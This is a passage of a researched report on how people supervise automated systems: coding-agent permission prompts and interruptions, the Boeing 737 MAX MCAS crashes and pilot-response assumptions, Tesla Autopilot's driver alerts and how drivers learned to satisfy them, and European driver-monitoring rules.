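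Anthropic publishes reasons for interruptions, which its model inferred from the surrounding conversation. The most common were that the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These categories give the purpose of an interruption but not the cue that prompted it. Logs also don't record what people noticed but decided to ignore, or whether anyone was watching the screen while the agent worked uninterrupted.

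Surveys fill this gap only with the reasons people give for intervening. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they intervened. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

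Researchers could learn which cues people use by varying the display, as in a control room. For example, they could hide the agent's reasoning from some users and its list of changed files from others, then compare how many planted mistakes each group caught. Eye tracking would help distinguish people who never saw a cue from those who saw it and did nothing.

### Better supervision or complacency

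Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. They may be supervising better, if they have moved their attention to where it is more useful, or they may be complacent, meaning that they check the automated system less than its reliability justifies.

The best argument against calling experienced developers complacent when they stop approving each action is that individual approval may achieve very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later group. If experienced developers did no better than these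 testers, those who gave up individual approval would lose the chance to stop about one dangerous command in seven.

The test may well underestimate users, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. The results are also not broken down by experience, so they don't show whether experts did better than novices. Anthropic published the test to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do object when a prompt concerns something they have a view about.

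The survey by Wu and colleagues gives more reason to suspect complacency. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. These are self-reports, and the survey did not compare novices with experts.

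The rate of interruption can't decide the question, because it doesn't distinguish useful interruptions from useless ones. Take two invented developers who each supervise 1,000 turns, of which 50 contain a serious mistake:

| | Mistakes interrupted | Sound turns interrupted | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 of 50 | 50 of 950 | 9% |
| Developer B | 5 of 50 | 85 of 950 | 9% |

Anthropic's figures would look the same for a developer who catches 80% of a coding agent's mistakes and seldom stops good work as for one who interrupts almost at random.

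An experiment could distinguish good supervision from complacency by planting mistakes in a safe copy of a project and randomly assigning novices and experts to approve each step or use automatic approval. The researchers would record the mistakes each person caught, the sound work they stopped, and the damage done before each intervention. If experts using automatic approval caught as many mistakes as experts approving each step, and caught them in time, they would be supervising well. If they caught fewer but felt equally confident, they would be complacent. Asking participants afterwards what the agent had changed, as Balepur and colleagues did with their students, would show whether they had followed the work or only waited for it to finish.

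Whether users can safely step in late probably depends on the action. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can interrupt it and restore the old version, so little is lost. An agent that deletes a database or sends an email may finish before anyone can react. In February, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, based on an analysis that also covered agents other companies had built on its models. If that estimate is roughly right and a system can recognise such actions beforehand, asking permission only for them would mean about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. Users might then read the prompts instead of clicking through them.

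## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumptions about trained pilots

An airline crew may be unable to recover if the aircraft dives just after take-off, so manufacturers must show beforehand that pilots can cope with a fault in time. When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds if one piece of flight control software acted wrongly. A false sensor reading set off that software on both Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

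### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how MCAS countered this. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

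Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, which tilt the stabiliser electrically. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, pilots had to move two cutout switches, which also disabled the electric trim, so they had to trim by hand.

### The cues Boeing counted on

Pilots received no alert when MCAS was acting. Boeing expected them to recognise a fault from a change in the flight path, a heavier control column and the movement of the trim wheel, which turns with the stabiliser. It expected them to respond by pulling back on the column and trimming away the extra force. If the nose-down movement was continuous, they were expected to recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure for it from memory, including use of the cutout switches. Boeing also assumed that none of this would take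 exceptional skill or strength.

The three-second figure, which Boeing took from FAA guidance, appears in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four grades. That rating exempted MCAS from more rigorous analyses, which, according to KNKT, could have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

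The cues were also less distinctive than the plan required. A trim wheel turns many times in a normal flight, so its movement alone doesn't indicate a fault. MCAS also stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, then started again, so they did not see the continuous movement Boeing expected them to recognise.

### What the Lion Air crew saw, heard and felt

On Flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. The table follows KNKT's account, with times counted from the first warning, which came as the nose lifted off the runway.

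| Time | Cue | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, starts and continues for most of the flight | The aircraft is about to stall |
| 0:09 | Airspeed disagreement: 164 knots on the captain's display, 173 on the first officer's | An airspeed fault |
| 0:37 | Altitude disagreement: 340 feet and 570 feet | An altimeter fault |
| 1:58 | Flaps fully up. The stabiliser moves nose-down for ten seconds, turning the trim wheel and making the column heavier | A stabiliser fault |
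| 2:25 | A recorded voice warns of low airspeed while the captain's display reads 306 knots | The aircraft is too slow |
| 2:42 | The first officer mentions a warning about the pressure that gives the controls their feel | A hydraulic fault |

The three cues that Boeing had counted on came nearly two minutes after the first warning, when the pilots were already dealing with an apparent stall and conflicting instruments. The Ethiopian crew faced a similar sequence. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, the stick shaker started, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS acted for nine seconds.

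### How one sensor set off so many alerts

The stall warning depends directly on the angle of attack, and the aircraft's computers also use it to correct airspeed and altitude readings. One false value therefore triggered MCAS and a stall warning, and made the two pilots' displays disagree on airspeed and altitude. The alerts indicated these effects of the fault but did not identify the sensor as the cause.

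Boeing had designed a message, "AOA DISAGREE", that would have identified the sensor fault. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing found the error after the MAX entered service, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for a later update. KNKT concluded that the missing message left the crew without valid information and kept engineers from finding the fault after the previous flight. Even with the message, the crew would have had to work out that a sensor fault was making the stabiliser move, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

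The alerts led the crew to the wrong checklist. The captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed about a minute after the first warning. The first officer did not perform them, and took three minutes and 40 seconds to find and start reading the checklist. The checklist could hardly have helped, because pilots were supposed to compare airspeeds once the aircraft was stable and in trim, and MCAS kept it from reaching that state. Pilots were also supposed to distrust readings that differed by more than 20 knots, but this crew's differed by about 15. Meanwhile, an air traffic controller gave them eight changes of heading.

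### How quickly the pilots responded

The Lion Air captain met the three-second assumption if pulling back on the column counts as the response, but not if he had to use the trim switches. When MCAS first acted, he pulled back in less than two seconds but trimmed only after MCAS had run for ten seconds. The second time, he trimmed after eight seconds. KNKT considers the delay understandable because pulling on the column had at first countered the nose-down movement. Like the drone pilots who noticed a drifting heading before any alarm, he was responding to the aircraft's behavior, in this case the rising force on the column.

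Over the next few minutes, the crew countered 21 activations in a row, taking about four or five seconds on average to respond, going by the times in the KNKT report. The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim. In the last minute, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. The aircraft dived even though he was eventually pulling on the control column with a force of 103 pounds (47 kg).

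Assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds was optimistic even for a clear alert. *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), cites simulator studies from the early 1980s on alerts that require immediate action. Pilots needed two to three seconds to detect the alert, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin, for a total of eight to eleven. On Flight 610, the first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser by 2.3 units on the trim scale in ten seconds. At that rate, a pilot would have about 0.7 units to undo after three seconds and about 1.8 after eight.

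Pilots respond much better when they have preparation and clear information. In another study that Cardosi and colleagues describe, pilots who received 40 seconds' notice of a possible collision responded to the order to climb or descend in less than two seconds on average. In a third, an automatic system unexpectedly levelled the aircraft during a descent. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out what was happening and responded correctly, taking 18 seconds on average. When a display showed the conflict between their settings and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly and sooner.

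### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had tested its assumptions on pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement, so there was no stick shaker and no disagreement between the displays. The pilots therefore received the cues that pointed to the stabiliser without any that suggested a different problem.

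KNKT identifies two further omissions in the tests. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but the tests covered only the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees. The NTSB says the tests went up to the maximum and does not mention this difference. Boeing also did not test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed them and decided that they were no worse than a single activation. They assumed that pilots would trim out each one, which was the response the tests were supposed to check.

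The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main ones called for manufacturers to consider how all the alerts from a failure affect pilots' recognition and response, for the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots will respond, and for aircraft to have diagnostic tools that show crews which action comes first. The Board compared the accidents with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

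None of the recommendations specifically addresses differences among pilots. The NTSB notes only that responses differed on all three flights it examined and that previous experience can affect how pilots respond. Clint Balog, a human performance specialist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused through an almost unlimited number of warnings, and that better testing could account for variations in skill.

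### The dispute over pilot skill

After the first crash, Boeing pointed out that emergency procedures for such a situation already existed. Fortune (2018) quoted a former airline pilot who asked why one Lion Air crew had coped and the next had not. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same stick shaker, instrument disagreements and nose-down movements. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, turned it off again and flew to Jakarta with manual trim.

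An engineer had briefed that crew about the aircraft's faults before take-off, which KNKT thinks may have helped them identify the problem. The accident crew, who flew next, had much less information, because the earlier captain had reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker, the cutout switches or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The accident crew do not discuss the maintenance log on the cockpit recording.

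Training records support the case that skill mattered. Instructors had repeatedly noted that the Flight 610 first officer had trouble handling the aircraft, and once that he had failed to identify the right checklist. They had told the captain to improve his teamwork. The first officer had 4,286 hours on the 737 and the captain 5,176, so flying hours would not have revealed the difference between them. But KNKT also judged it inappropriate for Boeing to rely on the memory procedure, because the MAX transition course did not review it and nothing in the cockpit connected the stabiliser's movement to the procedure.

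Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crash. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the Ethiopian final report listed MCAS activation as the sole probable cause, and the US and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the American view that proper use of existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". The NTSB added that Boeing had sent every operator information about MCAS four months before the crash, and that a bird had probably knocked the vane off the sensor.

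However, Aviation Week also reports that regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but not to give pilots formal training. The crew followed part of the instructions. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them soon after the second MCAS activation. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the electric trim back on, although the instructions said to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. MCAS activated again five seconds after those inputs.

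Pilot skill and preparation can explain why one crew landed and two did not, but they don't justify Boeing's assumptions, which were supposed to hold for ordinary trained pilots. Even the crew that landed needed several activations to recognise the problem. The NTSB found that the responses on all three flights did not match what Boeing had assumed. Its chairman stressed in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* that the 2019 report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report is therefore compatible with the Board's later criticism of the Ethiopian crew.

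### What the law and the FAA have changed

The FAA approved a modified MAX and new pilot training in November 2020, and Congress passed a law on aircraft certification the following month. The law's provisions on response times and alerts are in the U.S. Code section *Pilot training requirements* and the section after it. This report uses the text as it stood in April 2026.

- **Response times:** the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. These must rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and reflect scientific consensus. The duty begins only after the FAA issues certain regulations that the law calls for.
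- **Alerts:** since 27 December 2022, a new design must have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew to decide what to do first. Applications from before 27 December 2020 are exempt.
- **The 737 MAX:** one year after the FAA certifies the largest version, the 737-10, newly built MAX aircraft must have approved safety enhancements. After three years, every MAX in operation must have them.

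The FAA revised its rules on safety assessments in August 2024. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, deals with several of the gaps in the MCAS analysis. Under this guidance, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise an indication and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also analyse sensors that feed several systems, and allow for failures that are tolerable separately but catastrophic together.

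Much still depends on judgement. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. A manufacturer may assume the crew will respond successfully if specialists consider the indications recognisable and the workload acceptable, although complex cases may need a simulator test. In some cases, the guidance still allows the aircraft's own behaviour to serve as the warning, as Boeing had intended for MCAS.

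The 2020 law also requires the FAA's evaluations of new airliners to include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both US and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Cardosi and colleagues support using airline pilots because professional test pilots process information differently and aren't the best predictors of how typical pilots will behave. But these evaluations set training requirements, so they don't replace tests of the assumptions behind a hazard rating.

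The evaluations are also small, usually with two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. If one crew in ten would mishandle a failure, three crews would all handle it correctly 73% of the time. Evaluators would need 29 crews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mishandle it. A small evaluation can therefore reveal a common difficulty but easily miss one that affects a minority of pilots.

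Cardosi and colleagues object to including foreign pilots in tests because differences in training and culture make the results harder to interpret. They cite evidence that crews who spoke English as a second language responded more slowly to malfunctions when they had trouble with technical words in the handbook. But airlines around the world fly these aircraft, and both accident crews worked for foreign carriers. A handbook that slows some pilots in an emergency has a design problem, and testing only native English speakers would not reveal it.

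## Tesla Autopilot's alerts and drivers without training

A car owner can start supervising an autopilot on the day the car arrives, whereas airline pilots practise emergencies in a simulator before they supervise one with passengers on board. Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed and distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more, including steering on city streets. Both systems are partial automation, so the driver must watch throughout.

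### The display that drew criticism

In 2019, Cummings and Stimpson used the Tesla Model S as their example of a badly designed display. To confirm that Autopilot is working, the driver has to watch the road and compare it with the instrument panel behind the steering wheel. On that panel, faint blue lines mean the car detects the lane markings. A blue icon to the left of the speed means cruise control is on, and a blue steering wheel to the right means Autosteer is on. Cummings and Stimpson call this comparison a complex cognitive task for people with no formal training.

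When the driver had to take the wheel, Autopilot showed a small message, "Hold Steering Wheel", at the bottom of the panel. Cummings and Stimpson were not surprised that several drivers had crashed without understanding that the car was alerting them. Their source for those crashes dates from 2016, so their criticism of the display concerns early versions of Autopilot. It is also an expert judgement, since they did not test how many drivers noticed the message.

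### How the warnings escalate

The small message was only the first stage of Autopilot's alerts. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) gives timings for the later stages, measured from videos that owners had posted online. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the warnings in 2020 Model 3 cars with software from 2021 and 2022. The Model 3 has no panel behind the wheel, so a central touchscreen shows the alerts along with the speed, map and music.

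| Stage | Model S and Model X, about 2017 | Model 3, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Grey box with "Hold Steering Wheel"; after 2 seconds the panel's border pulses white | Small icon of grey hands, "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel", and a flashing blue light |
| First sound | One pair of beeps at 15 seconds | Hands turn red, with one short tone, after up to 15 seconds |
| Second sound | Two pairs of beeps at 25 seconds | Two short tones, up to 10 seconds later |
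| Lockout | Red message and continuous beeps at 30 seconds; the car slows, and its hazard lights flash at 37 seconds | Large red hands and a continuous tone; the car slows |

After a lockout, the driver can't use Autosteer again until the next trip. Of the seven manufacturers that Cabrall and colleagues compared, Tesla had the most warning stages. Volvo's system gave one warning that did not escalate, and Infiniti's appeared to give none. Carmakers start with gentle warnings to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving.

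Tesla also changed the wording from "Hold Steering Wheel" to "Apply slight turning force". The old message described the behavior Tesla wanted, while the new one describes the force that the sensor in the steering column detects. The new message is clearer, but it also shows drivers how little they have to do.

### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lent Model 3 cars to 14 people for a month each. None had used partial automation before, but they had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands, the touchscreen and the road.

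The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. They responded to 98% of these during the silent stage, after three seconds on average. Of the 69 alerts that reached the first sound, 56 went no further, so the sound usually got a response from drivers who had missed or ignored the icon.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended in the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
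| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers improved as measured by escalations and lockouts. But around the silent alerts, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the touchscreen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on things like phones and food. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended than they had in the first week.

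Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the alerts and found "windows of opportunity" for doing other things. The evidence that they learned when an alert would start is indirect. Drivers who knew the interval could have avoided alerts by moving the wheel just beforehand, yet alerts became more frequent. The drivers seem instead to have learned that the first stage of the alert was harmless and used it as a cue to move the wheel. Similarly, some people in Williams's drone experiment noticed a drifting heading and waited for the alarm.

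One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the first alert appeared. Those drivers may have thought they were doing what the car required. Three people tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds, which suggests that they had not understood the message either.

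The study had no comparison group without alerts, so it can't show that the alerts made drivers less attentive, since attention may decline anyway. CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020) describes an earlier IIHS study in which ten people drove with adaptive cruise control alone and ten with lane centring as well. Both groups were equally attentive at first, but over a month drivers became less attentive as they got used to lane centring. In a third study, 29 volunteers drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist and were distracted 30% of the time, according to Malay Mail (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that some grew more distracted over the month, while others were more distracted from the start. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only in the seconds around each alert, so their percentages are not comparable with the Volvo figure.

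### The least response that silences an alert

Tesla wanted drivers to pay attention, but the cars in this study could measure only turning force on the wheel and the use of certain controls. An attentive driver may rest a hand on the wheel without turning it, and in 52% of the alerts that ended in the silent stage, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel beforehand. Drivers can also produce the force without paying attention, and they silenced 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. They silenced another 554 by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel.

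In lens model terms, the car uses movement of the steering wheel as a cue to the driver's attention. The cue is valid only while drivers who move the wheel tend to be watching the road. When drivers learn to move the wheel without watching, the cue becomes less valid and the system gets worse at detecting inattentive drivers.

Drivers learn to nudge the wheel because the alert disappears as soon as they do. Looking up at the road doesn't clear it, because the force sensor can't detect where they are looking. The 14 drivers received an average of 276 alerts each, which gave them many chances to learn the difference. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

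The silent alert drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% before the alert to 56% during it, while the share spent looking at the touchscreen rose from 12% to 32%. A designer could avoid some of this by placing the alert closer to the driver's line of sight, or by using a vibration, which drivers can feel without looking away.

Crash records also show that drivers can satisfy the sensor without watching the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyses crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten seconds in 19.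 In a set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. Because the analysis covers only crashes, it can't show how often inattentive drivers avoided a collision or how often attentive ones prevented one.

A firm turn of the wheel switches Autosteer off but can leave cruise control on, so the car holds its speed and drifts out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which drivers appeared to have done this unintentionally, and 43 happened within five seconds of Autosteer switching off. The alerts may contribute to this mode confusion because they prompt drivers to apply force to the wheel, and too much force cancels the steering. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed.

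A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more closely than a sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel. General Motors was using one by 2017. Tesla's Model 3 had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring during the month-long study. Camera monitoring would avoid unnecessary alerts to drivers who are watching the road with still hands, and drivers could not get around it by resting a knee on the wheel. However, darkness and sunglasses can hide the eyes, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

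### Three cars of the same model

Drivers can learn when to expect alerts only if the alerts follow a pattern. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020), Bauchwitz and Cummings tested three 2018 Model 3s, hired through a car-sharing service, in March 2020. The same person drove each car on a North Carolina motorway and a closed track.

On the motorway, the driver kept his hands off the wheel until an alert appeared, moved the wheel to clear it, and let go again. At 70 mph, alerts came about every 32 seconds, while Tesla's documentation gave about 25. The interval was one of the more consistent results. In 5 of 149 cycles, Autopilot shut off after the driver responded. A second car swung from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips, which ended several runs early.

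The track tests covered situations in which a driver needs a warning:

| Test | Expected response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A lane shift and a barrier of cones, with Autopilot on at 25 mph | An alert at the lane shift | Alerts in 6, 3 and 7 of 10 runs for the three cars; the second car failed to avoid the cones in all 10 of its runs |
| Drifting out of the lane, with only cruise control on | An alert and corrective steering | Both in 21% of runs, an alert alone in about 30%, and neither in 50% |
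| Sharp curves without lane markings, with Autopilot on at 35 mph | An alert within 0.4 seconds of losing the markings | First alerts clustered at about 120, 640 and 1,250 feet into the curves |

In the last test, those distances correspond to roughly 2, 12 and 24 seconds of driving. The second car gave all five of the earliest alerts and five of the ten latest. The cars still stayed on the track and stopped safely in all 30 runs. Once an alert had started, its stages almost always followed Tesla's timings of 10 and 5 seconds.

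The most regular alerts, those about touching the wheel, gave drivers the least information about the road. A driver can easily learn how often to touch the wheel, but not whether the car will warn of roadworks. In the lane shift test, the cars gave an alert in 16 of 30 runs. If that rate held on real roads and each occasion were independent, a driver who passed three such sites would get an alert at all three about 15% of the time and at none about 10% of the time. One owner could reasonably conclude that the car always warns of roadworks, and another that it never does. The first belief is more dangerous because that owner may take silence to mean that the road is clear.

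Three cars are too few to describe the whole fleet. They also ran different software versions, one changed version between tests, and the second had a different computer and all-wheel drive. These differences make it hard to say what caused the inconsistency, but it is still a problem for drivers. Tesla updates its cars' software remotely, so what an owner has learned about the alerts may no longer hold after an update. A similar car that someone borrows or hires may also behave differently.

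### Experience and age

At the end of December 2022, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed with a suggestion that people who had driven over 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) should no longer get alerts about holding the wheel. Bishop (2023) reports in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* that Musk promised an update and that the regulator was looking into the possible removal of the alerts.

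The case for the change is that experienced drivers know the system's weaknesses and find constant reminders pointless. But a long record without a crash is weak evidence that a driver supervises the system well. If the system made a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles on average, a driver who never looked at the road would still have about a 90% chance of driving 10,000 miles without encountering one.

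The month-long study gives some evidence that experience makes drivers less attentive, but its drivers averaged fewer than 900 miles with Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues also couldn't separate growing familiarity with Autopilot from growing familiarity with the car. They don't know whether the drivers' habits had settled by the fourth week.

There is even less evidence on age. The 14 drivers were 25 to 58 years old, with an average age of 39, and 12 were men. The group was too small to compare younger and older drivers, and it included nobody of retirement age. NHTSA's crash analysis does not break its results down by age or experience. Older drivers may respond differently to these alerts, because the first stage depends on noticing a small icon and the next on hearing a short tone.

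### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, covering every model with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse. It also states that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to resolve the investigation. When NHTSA closed that investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

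The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- **Larger alerts:** on the Model 3 and Model Y, the text became bigger and moved higher on the screen.
- **Closer monitoring at the start:** the car checks the driver more strictly just after Autopilot comes on.
- **Stricter checks off the motorway:** these apply as the car approaches traffic lights and similar controls.
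- **Suspension:** drivers lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.
- **Single-pull activation:** one pull of the stalk turns on both features, and steering by hand then turns off both. The car slows noticeably, which tells the driver that Autopilot has stopped.

The last change could reduce mode confusion by adding a cue that drivers feel through the car's movement. However, Tesla left it off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

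NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update in April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Nine were frontal collisions and five involved unintentionally cancelled steering, so the types of crash that had led to the recall were still occurring. The crash count can't show whether the rate had changed without the number of miles driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage and counts of steering wheel warnings, with and without the update. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Those tests don't show how well the update works when the camera can see the driver.

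By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether people drive differently with the update. That month Tesla also stopped including Autosteer as standard with new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America. New buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to FSD for $99 a month, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). FSD's alerts will therefore become more important, but most published research is about Autopilot's alerts.

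The main investigation of FSD's alerts examines whether FSD can detect that glare, fog or dust has degraded its view and alert the driver in time to respond. NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. It covers more than three million cars, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for records that included an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek (2026) suspects that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but has not seen its contents.

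This kind of alert is harder to design than a reminder to hold the wheel, because the car must detect that its own perception has failed. Drivers will also see it too rarely to learn from practice. A driver used to silencing frequent reminders may mistake it for another reminder unless it looks and sounds different.

### Tesla's account of its safety record

Tesla's main defence is that its cars travel much further between crashes with Autopilot on than with it off. Tesla typically counts a crash when an airbag or similar device deploys. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police, and that Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

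Missing minor crashes need not distort a comparison between Teslas with Autopilot on and off if the same share is missing from both, but they do distort a comparison with national figures that include every crash reported to police. Tesla can also fairly object to comparing manufacturers by raw crash counts, because most of the others NHTSA questioned rely on customers to report crashes and so may miss more of them. NHTSA says it did not rely on such counts, and that Tesla's better reporting does not fully explain the difference between Tesla and the others.

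The more serious objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Suppose there is one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million on other roads, whether Autopilot is on or off. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the rates are:

$$\text{Autopilot: } 0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.325 \text{ crashes per million miles}$$

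$$\text{Manual: } 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.775 \text{ crashes per million miles}$$

Autopilot would appear to more than halve the crash rate even if it made no difference. A fair comparison would match the type of road, the weather and the driver. Even that comparison would measure the car and driver together, so it could not show whether the alerts had helped.

### UN Regulation 171

The United States has no binding standard for how partial automation must monitor or alert drivers. Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations have had one, UN Regulation 171, since September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible.

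The regulation requires the display to show clearly whether the assistance is off, ready or active, and requires the car to tell the driver when the system reaches its limits. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver is disengaged for about five seconds, it must tell them to hold the wheel or look at the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must give stronger warnings and eventually stop.

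Tesla's 2020 specification allowed much longer intervals without hands on the wheel, from 60 seconds at 25 mph down to 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 70 mph, a car covers about 500 feet in 5 seconds and about 3,300 feet in the 32 seconds that Bauchwitz and Cummings measured. A shorter interval for hands alone might just produce more nudges, so the eye-monitoring requirement is probably the more important difference.

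In 50 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A driver could have looked away for all of that time without the regulation requiring an alert.

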